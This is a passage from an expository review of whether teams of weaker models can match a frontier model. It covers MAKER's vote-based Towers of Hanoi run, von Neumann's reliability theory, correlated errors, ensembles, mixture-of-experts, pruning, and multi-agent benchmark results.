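In MAKER, each call to the model produces one move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of all 20 disks and a short procedure. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and a program copies both into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out every move before the previous one, so it is as short at move 900,000 as at move 2.

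The program sends each prompt several times and treats the replies as votes. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position match. The program accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other answer. In the full run k was 3, so a move took three calls if the first three replies agreed.

The program also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and queries the model again. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed in early tests that when a model's reasoning goes wrong, its reply tends to be long and badly formatted. Repairing the format, as engineers normally try to do, would therefore keep replies that are more likely than usual to be wrong.

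### How voting changes the odds

Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and that all the wrong replies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and this new sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as the original. Every winning sequence has a losing partner of this kind, so the vote gets the step right with probability

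1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If errors on different steps are independent, the chance of getting all s steps right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

For the 20-disk puzzle and a model that is right 99% of the time, this gives:

| Required lead (k) | Expected number of wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | About 10,500 | About 10^−4,577 | 1 |
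| 2 | 107 | About 3 × 10^−47 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

Going from practically no chance of success to near certainty takes only about four times as many calls. Raising the required lead k by one makes a wrong decision 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times longer with the same chance of success. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) calls on average, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s. The votes on one move can run in parallel, but the moves have to happen in order.

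### Why larger steps cost more

A call could also make m moves at once, which would mean fewer calls. But two replies then count as the same vote only if they agree on all m moves. At 99% accuracy per move, 37% of replies are entirely right when m is 100, and 0.004% when m is 1,000. The wrong replies mostly go wrong in different places, so they rarely match each other either, and the program has to keep sampling until some answer pulls ahead. Meyerson and colleagues put the total cost at roughly

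c · s · k / (p^(m−1) · (2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of generating one move. With the same k, calls of 100 moves make the task 2.7 times as expensive as calls of one move. Calls of 1,000 moves make it about 23,000 times as expensive.

This exponential growth comes from comparing whole replies. A program that compared long replies move by move, or that could check each move against the rules, would avoid much of it. The formula also leaves out the prompt, which a system with one call per move has to process over a million times. The best step size on another task could therefore be larger than one move.

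### Error rates and costs in practice

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on random moves, which was easy because they already knew the right answer to every one. The error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. Small models without special training in reasoning made about as few errors as some reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, had the lowest error rate of the proprietary models, but GPT-4.1 mini was by far the cheapest of them for a 95% chance of a perfect run. GPT-4.1 nano was cheaper per token and would still have cost more overall. The more expensive reasoning models would have cost more than GPT-4.1 mini even if they never made a mistake, because asking them just once per move was already too expensive. (An open model, gpt-oss-20B, had the lowest projected cost of all, but the service hosting it was less reliable.)

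These prices are all for models that produce one move at a time. A short program of the kind Lawsen asked for prints the full solution for almost nothing. MAKER made more than 3.1 million calls, with replies typically at least about 250 tokens long, for a total of some 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues accept that code would solve the puzzle and use the puzzle only to test reliability over a very long task. Their claim that a team did what no single model could therefore holds only if the single model has to write out the moves itself.

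GPT-4.1 mini got about one move in 1,000 wrong when its replies were short. At that rate, the formula gives about a 99.9% chance of a perfect run with a lead of three. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, but they were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate.

Discarding long or badly formatted replies mattered more for how often two replies were wrong on the same move. If errors were independent, the first two replies should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the entire run. The number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues allowed long replies and repaired bad formatting. It fell when they discarded those replies instead, though a few moves remained unusually hard for no obvious reason.

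The worst of these was step 10,241, which took 18 rounds of voting. The third peg held eleven disks, with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top, and the second peg held only disk 13. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some replies moved disk 13 to the third peg because they treated disk 14 as the top one. In the resulting position, some of these replies listed disk 13 at the top of the peg and others at the bottom, so the program counted them as two different answers. If it had compared only the moves, it would have counted these votes together and the vote would have been closer. The right answer still won, and its lead kept growing when Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples afterwards.

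### Von Neumann's unreliable components

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that appeared in print in 1956, asked how to build a dependable computer from parts that sometimes fail. In his model, each part gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of everything else. His first method runs three copies of a circuit and passes their outputs to a part that reports the majority. This part is itself unreliable. If each copy is wrong with probability η, the reported majority is wrong with probability

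ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Repeating the process keeps errors under control only if ε is below 1/6. If parts fail 8% of the time, the error rate settles at around 10%. Above the 1/6 limit, the error rate drifts towards 50% and the output becomes useless. A version that works for any circuit needs ε below 0.73% and roughly triples the number of parts for every step in series. A calculation with 160 such steps would multiply the number of parts by 3^160, or about 2 × 10^76, which von Neumann estimated to be somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

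His second method, multiplexing, needs far fewer parts. It replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do. After each operation, extra parts push the bundle back towards one of the two extremes, before errors can build up. This works if ε is below 1.07%. With ε at 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires fails 2.7% of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 fails less than once in a billion operations. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for an average of eight hours between errors.

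MAKER needs about three calls per move, largely because an ordinary program, which almost never makes a mistake, counts the votes and carries the messages. With a perfect counter, parts that fail 0.5% of the time would reach the reliability in von Neumann's example if the winning answer had to lead by six votes, which takes about six tries per operation. A perfect counter also raises the highest tolerable error rate from around 1% to just under 50%. A team of language models can therefore correct its errors with few extra calls as long as the program that runs it is reliable. If another language model judged the votes, its errors would again limit the reliability of the whole system.

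Both calculations assume that errors are independent. Von Neumann called his version of this assumption unrealistic, because a part's failures may depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings.

### Reliability and skill

Meyerson and colleagues gave MAKER a strategy known to work and told it what counted as a step. Each step was easy for the model, and its errors were close to independent. Cognizant, the company behind the system, likewise describes the result in its summary, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), as execution of a known plan, and leaves planning and the generation of ideas for later work.

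Voting selects the most common answer, even if it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on some step and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to 2%. A long task that includes such a step can succeed no more often than the step itself. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that when a single reply is right less than half the time, adding voters drives the chance of a correct majority towards zero. If the wrong answers vary, the right one can still win with less than half of the votes, as long as it is the most common.

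Steps like this can be hard to find in advance. In two test runs over the same 10,000 random moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice. But if a model usually makes the same mistake on one move in a million, a test of 10,000 moves has a 1% chance of including such a move, while the full puzzle has a 65% chance. The model would probably do very well in the test and then fail the full puzzle, however many votes the program took.

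Milder correlations also limit how much extra votes help. A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that N voters whose correctness has an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and adding more voters never raises that number above ten.

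Errors on knowledge questions appear to be much more correlated than slips on an easy puzzle. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from different companies. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model and about 75% for the average one. The paper concludes that voting doesn't help, which is too strong, because the vote beat the average model. But 15 independent models of average accuracy would have scored about 98% by voting.

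Asking one model repeatedly can be even less useful. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to predict how individual people would vote, and Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of the people. It repeated its mistakes from run to run, so five runs were no more accurate than one.

Checking answers can help where voting fails. Aksu shows that if a check accepts right answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by β/α, provided the checker's errors are independent of the model's. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and the check accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. The odds of being right rise from 1:4 to 22.5:1, so an accepted answer is right about 96% of the time, and it takes about five attempts to get one. But the check can't help if the model never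 produces the right answer.

Voting therefore makes a model more reliable at steps it usually gets right, and checking does the same for steps it only sometimes gets right, but neither gives the model a skill it lacks.

### When the steps are not given

In a smaller experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had the model divide the problems itself. Several calls each propose a way to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results. Other calls vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on each part, up to five levels deep. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini got every five-digit by five-digit problem right and reached 95% on six-digit by six-digit problems, beating a single call on both. This shows that a weak model can sometimes divide a task by itself, but multiplication is a favourable case because standard methods for splitting it up are in school textbooks.

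Each step also has one exact answer, which makes votes easy to count. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) tries to make votes comparable in business tasks too, by dividing the work into units on which several agents will produce similar outputs. This is harder for a research plan or an essay, where two good answers may have little in common. On difficult competition mathematics, *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) reports that many problems took two to four steps of up to 4,000 tokens each, while a strong model answering directly often needed a budget of more than 20,000. The paper calls this a preliminary observation and doesn't claim that dividing problems generally saves money.

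Open-ended research may lose information each time one agent reports to another. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) estimates that a system with one extra layer of agents delivers 54% of the findings a single agent would, and a system with two extra layers delivers 29%. Part of the loss comes from misunderstood instructions, which affect about one handoff in sixteen. But the extra layers also leave the top agent with less to read, so fewer errors get into its context.

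The size of this loss is uncertain. Most of the estimate comes from measuring how often a single agent used a search result in its next turn when the search had returned only one. An agent may have good reason to ignore an irrelevant result, and no agent was passing a summary to another. Some loss is still plausible, and MAKER avoided it only because the position of the 20 disks is a complete summary of everything that came before.

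Errors in realistic tasks also spread from step to step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that, in agent runs of 20 to 200 steps, one wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Software agents often recovered because their environment gave them detailed feedback that exposed mistakes they had overlooked. Agents that operated a computer through its screen tended to notice that something was wrong but stayed stuck without such feedback.

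## Training many small or narrow networks in place of one large one

Voting and checking make a model more reliable but don't add skills, so a team of weaker models can match a frontier model only if training gives its members the skills they need. Developers could train several small models on the same broad text and average their outputs, or train each model for a narrower job.

### Ensembles and larger single models

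*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) compared ensembles with larger single models when text is scarce but computing power is plentiful. Every model trained on the same 200 million tokens of web text, and the best models of each size went through them 8 or 16 times. The researchers measured loss, the average error of a model's next-token predictions, on text held out from training. Lower loss is better, and a loss of L nats means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about e^−L.

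With standard settings, the largest model did worse than a medium-sized one because it overfitted, which means that it learned accidental details of its training text. Kim and colleagues prevented this with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. The loss then fell steadily with size, roughly as

3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02,

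where N is the number of parameters in billions. However large the model, its loss would therefore stay above 3.43.

Ensembles of 300-million-parameter models had an estimated loss limit of 3.34, compared with 3.43 for single models, which corresponds to about 9% more probability on the correct token. An ensemble of four, with 1.2 billion parameters in total, reached 3.37, while the formula gives about 3.47 for a single model of that size. The members differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Ensembles of 150-million-parameter models had a limit above 3.43, so no number of them would match a large enough single model.

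Averaging several networks is equivalent to using one wider network, so a large enough single network could copy any of these ensembles. The ensemble's advantage must therefore come from how networks learn. Experiments by Kim and colleagues support this. They used distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of another model or an ensemble. An eight-member ensemble generated text, and they trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mix of this text and the original text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. One small network could therefore achieve most of the ensemble's improvement, though ordinary training hadn't produced such a network. Even text from a single 300-million-parameter model helped a new model of the same size, which reached a loss of about 3.43.

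The gains also carried over to test scores. Kim and colleagues further trained eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. When combined, the copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 35.8% for a single copy. A single model trained on 73 billion tokens, with less carefully chosen settings, scored 39.2%.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found a larger advantage for ensembles when training for up to 40 passes over 100 million tokens. Ensembles of four models had losses 0.12 to 0.20 nats lower than wider or deeper single models with the same total number of parameters. However, these models used no weight decay, which large models need most when text is scarce. Better settings would probably have narrowed the gap, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest some of it would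 have remained.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) reported a less favourable result in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They combined two or three existing models at a time, including models from the public Pythia family, which had trained on 300 billion tokens with little repetition. Most of these ensembles had a higher loss than a single model with the same total number of parameters, though the gap generally shrank as the models grew.

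### Shared error and disagreement

Averaging helps only with errors that differ between members. Suppose E members each predict a number, and that S is the average of one member's squared error. Let C be the average product of two different members' errors on the same input. The mean squared error of the ensemble is then

C + (S − C) / E.

If S is 10 and C is 4, a single network has an error of 10, an ensemble of four has 5.5 and an ensemble of a hundred has 4.06. No ensemble gets below 4, because every member shares the errors in C. These include errors caused by gaps in the training text and by patterns too complex for any network of that size. Yang and colleagues trained 20 language models on the same text and found that the removable part of their training loss also fell roughly in proportion to 1/E.

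Kim and colleagues point to one explanation for the disagreement, from earlier theoretical work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. Data often contains several clues that are each good enough to get most answers right. A single network tends to learn only one of them, while networks with different starting points learn different ones, so their average can use them all.

Most of the error in large models appears to be shared among ensemble members. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text is not fully predictable. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated how much of the avoidable loss an unlimited ensemble would remove. For models with a trillion parameters, their central projections range from 13% to 33%, depending on the model family. These are long extrapolations from much smaller models, and they depend on an uncertain estimate of how unpredictable text is.

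This removable share seems to grow with model size. In one family, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the avoidable loss by about 44% but the disagreement between members by only about 31%. The benefit of enlarging the model therefore shrinks faster than the benefit of adding members, but each tenfold increase raises the benefit of averaging relative to enlargement by only about 23%. If doubling a model now helps twice as much as adding a second member, and these trends continue, the two would help equally only once the models were about 2,000 times larger.

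Ensemble members can disagree several times as much on specialised material such as chess games, music notation and formal proofs, and some ensembles already outperform the larger model on it.

Members also need separate training from early on. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models that shared between 0.5% and 62.5% of their training before they diverged. The formula they fitted predicts that sharing the first half of training would remove about 63% of the disagreement that fully separate training produces, and that sharing the first 90%, which is beyond the range they tested, would remove about 82%. A team of lightly modified copies of one model will therefore tend to make the same mistakes. Rewarding the members for disagreeing helped little because it made each member less accurate.

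### Scarce text and repeated passes

The amount of fresh text probably explains much of the difference between these studies. A network that goes over the same text many times begins to fit quirks of that text. The resulting error differs between networks with different starting points, so averaging their predictions removes much of it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the part of the loss that averaging can remove grew about tenfold between the first few passes and the fortieth. Larger models overfit sooner, and the best number of passes fell from 21 for the smallest model to 6 for the largest. When there is plenty of fresh text, models overfit much less, and more of their error is the kind that a larger model can reduce.

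Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, worked out when a second member becomes worthwhile. They trained models of up to 398 million parameters on 25 to 400 million tokens and adjusted weight decay and other settings for each size. Their rule of thumb is that an ensemble is the better use of computing power once the training budget exceeds about

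1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9

arithmetic operations, where U is the number of different tokens available.

For 100 million tokens, an ensemble becomes the better use of compute at about 2 × 10^19 operations. That is about 7,000 times the 3 × 10^15 operations called for by a widely used guideline for training on fresh text, which is 20 tokens per parameter and a single pass. If the threshold rule held for 10 trillion tokens, which is far beyond the range tested, the threshold would be 7 × 10^28 operations, about 2,300 times what the guideline calls for.

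The exact threshold depends on the training method. In Kim and colleagues' runs, two 300-million-parameter models outperformed one 600-million-parameter model at about a seventh of the budget that the rule gives for their text. But the evidence suggests that a developer with enough fresh text should usually train a larger model. That could change, since Kim and colleagues estimate that computing power for training grows fourfold a year and web text only 3%. At those rates, a 2,300-fold gap would close in about six years.

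### Boosting

Boosting trains the members of an ensemble one after another, so that later ones concentrate on what earlier ones got wrong. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that this can turn a weak training method into a strong one. If a method produces classifiers that answer yes-or-no questions slightly better than chance, whatever mix of examples it trains on, then applying it repeatedly to carefully chosen mixes and combining the results can bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero.

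Schapire's construction starts with a classifier trained on ordinary examples. A second classifier trains on a mix in which the first is right exactly half the time, so it has to learn something the first did not. A third trains only on examples where the first two disagree, and the final output is the majority vote of all three. If each is wrong with probability at most α on its own mix, the vote is wrong with probability at most 3α² − 2α³. Three classifiers that each erred independently with probability α would have the same bound, but Schapire's construction reaches it by choosing the training examples, without assuming independence.

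Each of the three classifiers can itself be a vote among three others, and so on. If the basic classifiers are wrong 40% of the time, five levels of voting, with 243 classifiers, reduce the error to 2.8%. Six levels, with 729, reduce it to 0.24%.

The assumption is hardest to satisfy on tasks where a single small network does worst. It requires a small network to beat chance even on a mix mostly of cases that other small networks got wrong. On the sawtooth with about a million pieces, a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units can beat chance by only about 0.1 percentage points. Each level of voting multiplies such a small advantage by about 1.5 and the number of networks by three. Even reaching a 40% error rate this way would take hundreds of thousands of networks, while someone who knew the pattern could design an exact ensemble of about 1,049. The theorem also assumes that every question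 has a definite right answer, but the next word in a text often doesn't have one.

### Stored facts and reasoning

Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek's V4, contain many narrow sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. They can be used to test whether adding more narrow experts works as well as making the experts larger. The experts train together and share the model's attention layers, so their computations can be combined far more closely than those of separate models that exchange text.

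Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mixture of Parrots* that for some problems, no number of narrow experts is enough. One such problem is to determine, from a list of direct links between n points, whether any point is linked to both the start and the destination. This is Alice and Bob's calendar problem in another form. One part of the prompt contains the start's links, another contains the destination's, and a point linked to both is like a time slot that is free in both calendars.

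In a single-layer transformer, attention has to compress all this information into one vector before any expert receives it. If the vector is too narrow, some information is lost and adding experts can't recover it, so the width must grow almost in proportion to n. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, can solve the problem with a width of n. Dividing the same number of parameters among enough experts makes each expert too narrow.

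The proof covers only one-layer models that answer immediately. More layers or a chain of thought would give the model more chances to retrieve the information it needs, as in the composition problems.

Memorising facts is different because only one expert needs to store each fact. Jelassi and colleagues showed this with 12-layer models that had 8 to 64 experts and used two per token. They trained the models on made-up phone books and measured the largest book from which each model could recall at least 90% of the numbers. That size depended on the total number of parameters, regardless of how few were active at once. A model that used 42 million parameters per token could memorise more than a dense model ten times that size.

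When models were trained on a million examples of finding the shortest route between two points in a 50-point network, adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model helped little on new networks, while making a dense model wider steadily improved its accuracy. The same pattern appeared in language models trained on about 65 billion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models roughly matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on questions about world knowledge, but did worse than them on common-sense and mathematics tests. On those tests, they did about as well as dense models with the same training loss.

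Later work found that extra experts can reduce reasoning ability. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. Accuracy on factual questions kept improving as they added experts. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first but could then fall, even while training loss continued to improve. Coding accuracy declined similarly in models that used many parameters per token. Neither reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, nor a vote among 128 answers per problem removed the decline in mathematics.

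Scarce text may again be part of the reason. Mathematical accuracy was highest at around 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all the experts, or about 6 billion parameters for this amount of text. With more parameters than that, each expert has too few examples to learn from. Nakamura and colleagues note that more text might make more experts useful for reasoning too. They also found that using more experts for each token improved reasoning even when the total parameter count stayed the same. DeepSeek's V4 uses only about 3% of its parameters for each token, but that is still 49 billion, so its many experts add to a large amount of computation per token rather than replace it.

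### Specialists with a shared start

Separate models can also specialise by subject. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) automatically sorted web documents into 16 groups by meaning. They first trained one model on the full collection, then made 16 copies and trained each further on one group. For each new text, a router compares the start with the groups and chooses one specialist to handle it.

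Sixteen specialists with 2.7 billion parameters each did 0.6% better on average over eight question-answering tests than a single 6.7-billion-parameter model with the same total training budget. Specialists with 1.3 billion parameters each did worse than the single model. The larger specialists have about 43 billion parameters in total, so they need much more storage than the single model, but the system uses only 2.7 billion parameters to answer a question.

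Specialists at these sizes needed a shared start. Those with 1.3 billion parameters that trained only on their own group from the beginning did much worse than a single model of the same size trained on everything. Specialists of this size did best with about 340 billion tokens of shared training followed by only about 24 billion for each specialist, so each was mostly a general model with some extra training in its subject.

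The subjects also overlapped more than their labels suggest. When Seto and colleagues kept only seven of the 16 specialists, chosen to suit the tests, average accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Keeping only the two that best suited one broad test lowered accuracy by up to three points. Pure facts were easier to divide. In a small experiment with two unrelated phone books, a single tiny model couldn't memorise both in the time allowed, but two copies that separated early in training each learned its own book much better.

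### Learning a narrow job from its parts

A narrow job may depend on simpler skills that are hard to learn from examples of the job itself. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrated this with an artificial task. Each input contained 64 bits, plus a few extra bits that selected a job. Each of four simple jobs was to determine whether a certain set of four bits contained an even or odd number of 1s. The composite job was to do this for all 16 of those bits together. The network had to learn from the examples which bits mattered.

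When the training examples included the simple jobs, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite job, most of them within 200 million examples. None of 40 networks trained on the composite job alone had learned it after 2 billion examples.

The difference arises partly because there are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 5 × 10^14 ways to choose 16. Partial progress doesn't help either, since a network that uses 15 of the right 16 bits still does no better than chance. A network that has already learned the simple jobs only has to combine four results. Networks with two hidden layers learned the composite job much faster than those with one, probably because the second layer could build on what the first had computed.

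Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. They point out that self-driving cars, for example, don't need to train on a broad collection of text. Anyone who knows the parts of the composite task could also divide it easily, by training four small networks on one simple task each and a fifth to combine their answers. The difficulty comes from training a network only on the composite task.

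In 2022, Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua studied models that write a sequence of outputs and are trained on the correct intermediate results as well as the final answer. They proved that gradient training can efficiently teach such a model any task made up of a polynomial number of simple steps, each of which depends on only a fixed number of earlier results. This holds even if the model couldn't learn the task from final answers alone.

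Their main example is also a parity task with a hidden set of bits. Finding the parity of 16 bits takes 15 steps if each step combines two earlier values. A learner that receives the correct result of every step has to consider at most about 3,000 pairs at each step, instead of 5 × 10^14 possible sets of 16 bits.

The theorem requires someone to supply those intermediate results, and anyone who can do that for this task already knows which bits matter. Models can sometimes find useful steps themselves. For example, Mirtaheri and colleagues trained a model on its own successful routes through a map. That worked because a program could check the routes and the model already succeeded on about a fifth of its first attempts. On the composite parity task, a network that guesses would be right half the time, so checking its final answers would hardly help identify good steps.

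### Cutting down a broad model

Developers can also make a narrow model from a broad one by pruning it, which means removing units from the trained network. They usually then train the pruned network further to recover lost performance.

Michaud and colleagues compared pruning with distillation and with training from scratch. In one test, they tried to make small networks that recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy, starting from a general digit recogniser with two hidden layers of 1,200 units. Pruning generally produced smaller networks from fewer examples than the other two methods. It was also the only method that consistently reached the target with fewer than 25 hidden units.

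They found something similar when they made models that specialise in Python code. Pruning and retraining a Llama model with about a billion parameters took much less data to reach a given training loss at a given size than distilling a new model from a larger Llama model or training one from scratch. They call this result tentative because they did little to optimise the settings. It supports pruning as a way to get a narrow model from a broad one, but the comparison doesn't count the training needed to make the broad model.

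After some retraining, models with random units removed did as well as models with the units that had the smallest estimated effect on Python removed. The knowledge needed for Python therefore doesn't seem to be in a separate set of units that engineers could extract.

Unwanted skills can be hard to remove by pruning, which matters if the purpose of a narrow model is safety. Michaud and colleagues took networks that had learned two composite parity tasks and pruned as much as they could while keeping the ability to do one of them. A little retraining could often restore some of the ability to do the other. When they first trained the network on the wanted task with a penalty that pushed whole units towards zero, they could remove more units and could no longer restore the unwanted ability. They also pruned language models for Python, but didn't test whether those models had lost their other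 abilities.

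## Teams of language models on realistic tasks

Artificial tasks such as parity make it easy to see why a team succeeds or fails, but counting bits doesn't require a team of language models. On more realistic tasks, such as analysing a company's accounts or fixing a software bug, each model usually works as an agent. It chooses an action, such as a web search, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it has an answer.

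Reports on teams of agents often mix up two questions: whether a team does better than a single copy of the same model, and whether a team of weaker models can match a stronger one. Only the second is about replacing a frontier model, but its answer partly depends on the first. If a team of copies scores no higher than one copy, it can't match a stronger model.

### Teams and single agents that use the same model

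*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025; later revised and extended) is the most systematic comparison so far. The researchers, from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, covering 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement.

In an independent team, three agents work separately, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands out sub-tasks to three agents and combines their results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate for several rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, and its workers also message each other. In the main experiment, all the agents in a team used the same model. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools, and an average of about 4,800 tokens of reasoning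 per attempt.

| Task set | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% |

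The centralized team did best on financial analysis, with a relative gain of 80.8%. The largest loss was 70%, on the Minecraft tasks, where independent teams succeeded only 17% of the time. The average change over all task sets and kinds of team was −0.3%. The table makes teams look somewhat better than they are, because it shows only the best of four arrangements, chosen after the results were known.

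Financial questions divide easily. One agent can read the news and regulatory announcements while a second reads company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent reading these sources one at a time didn't cover enough of them. In Minecraft, a single agent crafts a wall in three turns: it looks up the recipe, places six blocks, and crafts the wall. The centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory they could all already see, and a third to do the crafting. The agents' messages used tokens and saved no time, much as the theorems on tasks with many sequential steps would suggest.

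Kim, Gu and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts how often a system succeeds. They derived from it a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent gets about 45% of tasks right. This is plausible, since a strong agent leaves fewer mistakes for a team to correct, while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

The evidence for the exact threshold is weak. The threshold comes from the ratio of two coefficients, 0.040 and 0.236, and the first is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six task sets. The task sets also don't follow the rule closely. Financial analysis and command-line work have almost the same single-agent score, but only financial analysis gains much from a team. How easily the work divides seems to matter more than the single-agent score.

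The regression explains about 37% of the variation in success between configurations that it wasn't fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version, with only a general score for the model, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The full regression correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations from the same six task sets. But when Kim, Gu and colleagues tried it on three newer models, it wrongly predicted for all three that the hybrid team would do best.

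Their most striking figures concern errors. Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams, in which an orchestrator checks the work. This doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The figures estimate, from records of the tokens used, how much extra work coordination failures caused. In terms of results, independent teams failed 63% of tasks, centralized teams 54% and single agents 53%. Some kind of checking does seem necessary, since independent teams had the lowest success rate overall. (They aren't ensembles in the usual sense, because nobody averaged their answers or took a vote.)

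Even where teams performed as well as a single agent, they were less efficient. A centralized team took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for one agent, and had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the matched budgets, because equal token use and nearly equal success rates would have given nearly equal successes per token. The teams presumably used many tokens that were not counted toward those budgets.

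### A test with customers

The six task sets don't involve anyone besides the agents. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with a language model playing the customer. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent looked up and changed records, and a third gave advice on company policy. All three used the same model as the single agent the team was compared with. The experiment covered six models and about 7,950 conversations.

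The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the main technical checks, and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, the weighted average loss was 28 percentage points. In two combinations the single agent clearly scored below 45%, so the rule predicts a team should help, but the team lost 13 and 22 points. These teams could write up to four times as many tokens as a single agent wrote in a fairly long conversation. With no limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

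Some of this loss comes from the design of the team. The orchestrator couldn't see the definitions of the tools that the second agent used, and only about a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. Yang and Shi had set a minimum of 90% before the experiment. They later found a fix that raised the share to 72% in a small trial, but they didn't repeat the main experiment. Many conversations also ran out of tokens. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 91% of the telephone cases alone and 11% as a team, which used up its token budget in 68% of conversations. The results are stronger evidence against this team design than against teams in customer service generally.

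Yang and Shi also point out a statistical problem with rules like the 45% one. If a single agent scores unusually well by luck, the team's gain over it looks unusually small. Gains will therefore appear to shrink as single-agent scores rise, even if the model's ability has no effect on how much a team helps.

Other evidence is mixed on whether weak models gain more from teamwork. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks in a changing environment, suggests that they do. It reports that delegating sub-tasks helped Llama 4 Maverick, the weaker of two models, and reduced its tool-use errors. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found the opposite pattern in eleven models. The weakest lost roughly half of their solo success when they had to coordinate, while stronger models lost less. Both findings could be true, since a weak model has more room to improve but is also more likely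 to misunderstand a message.

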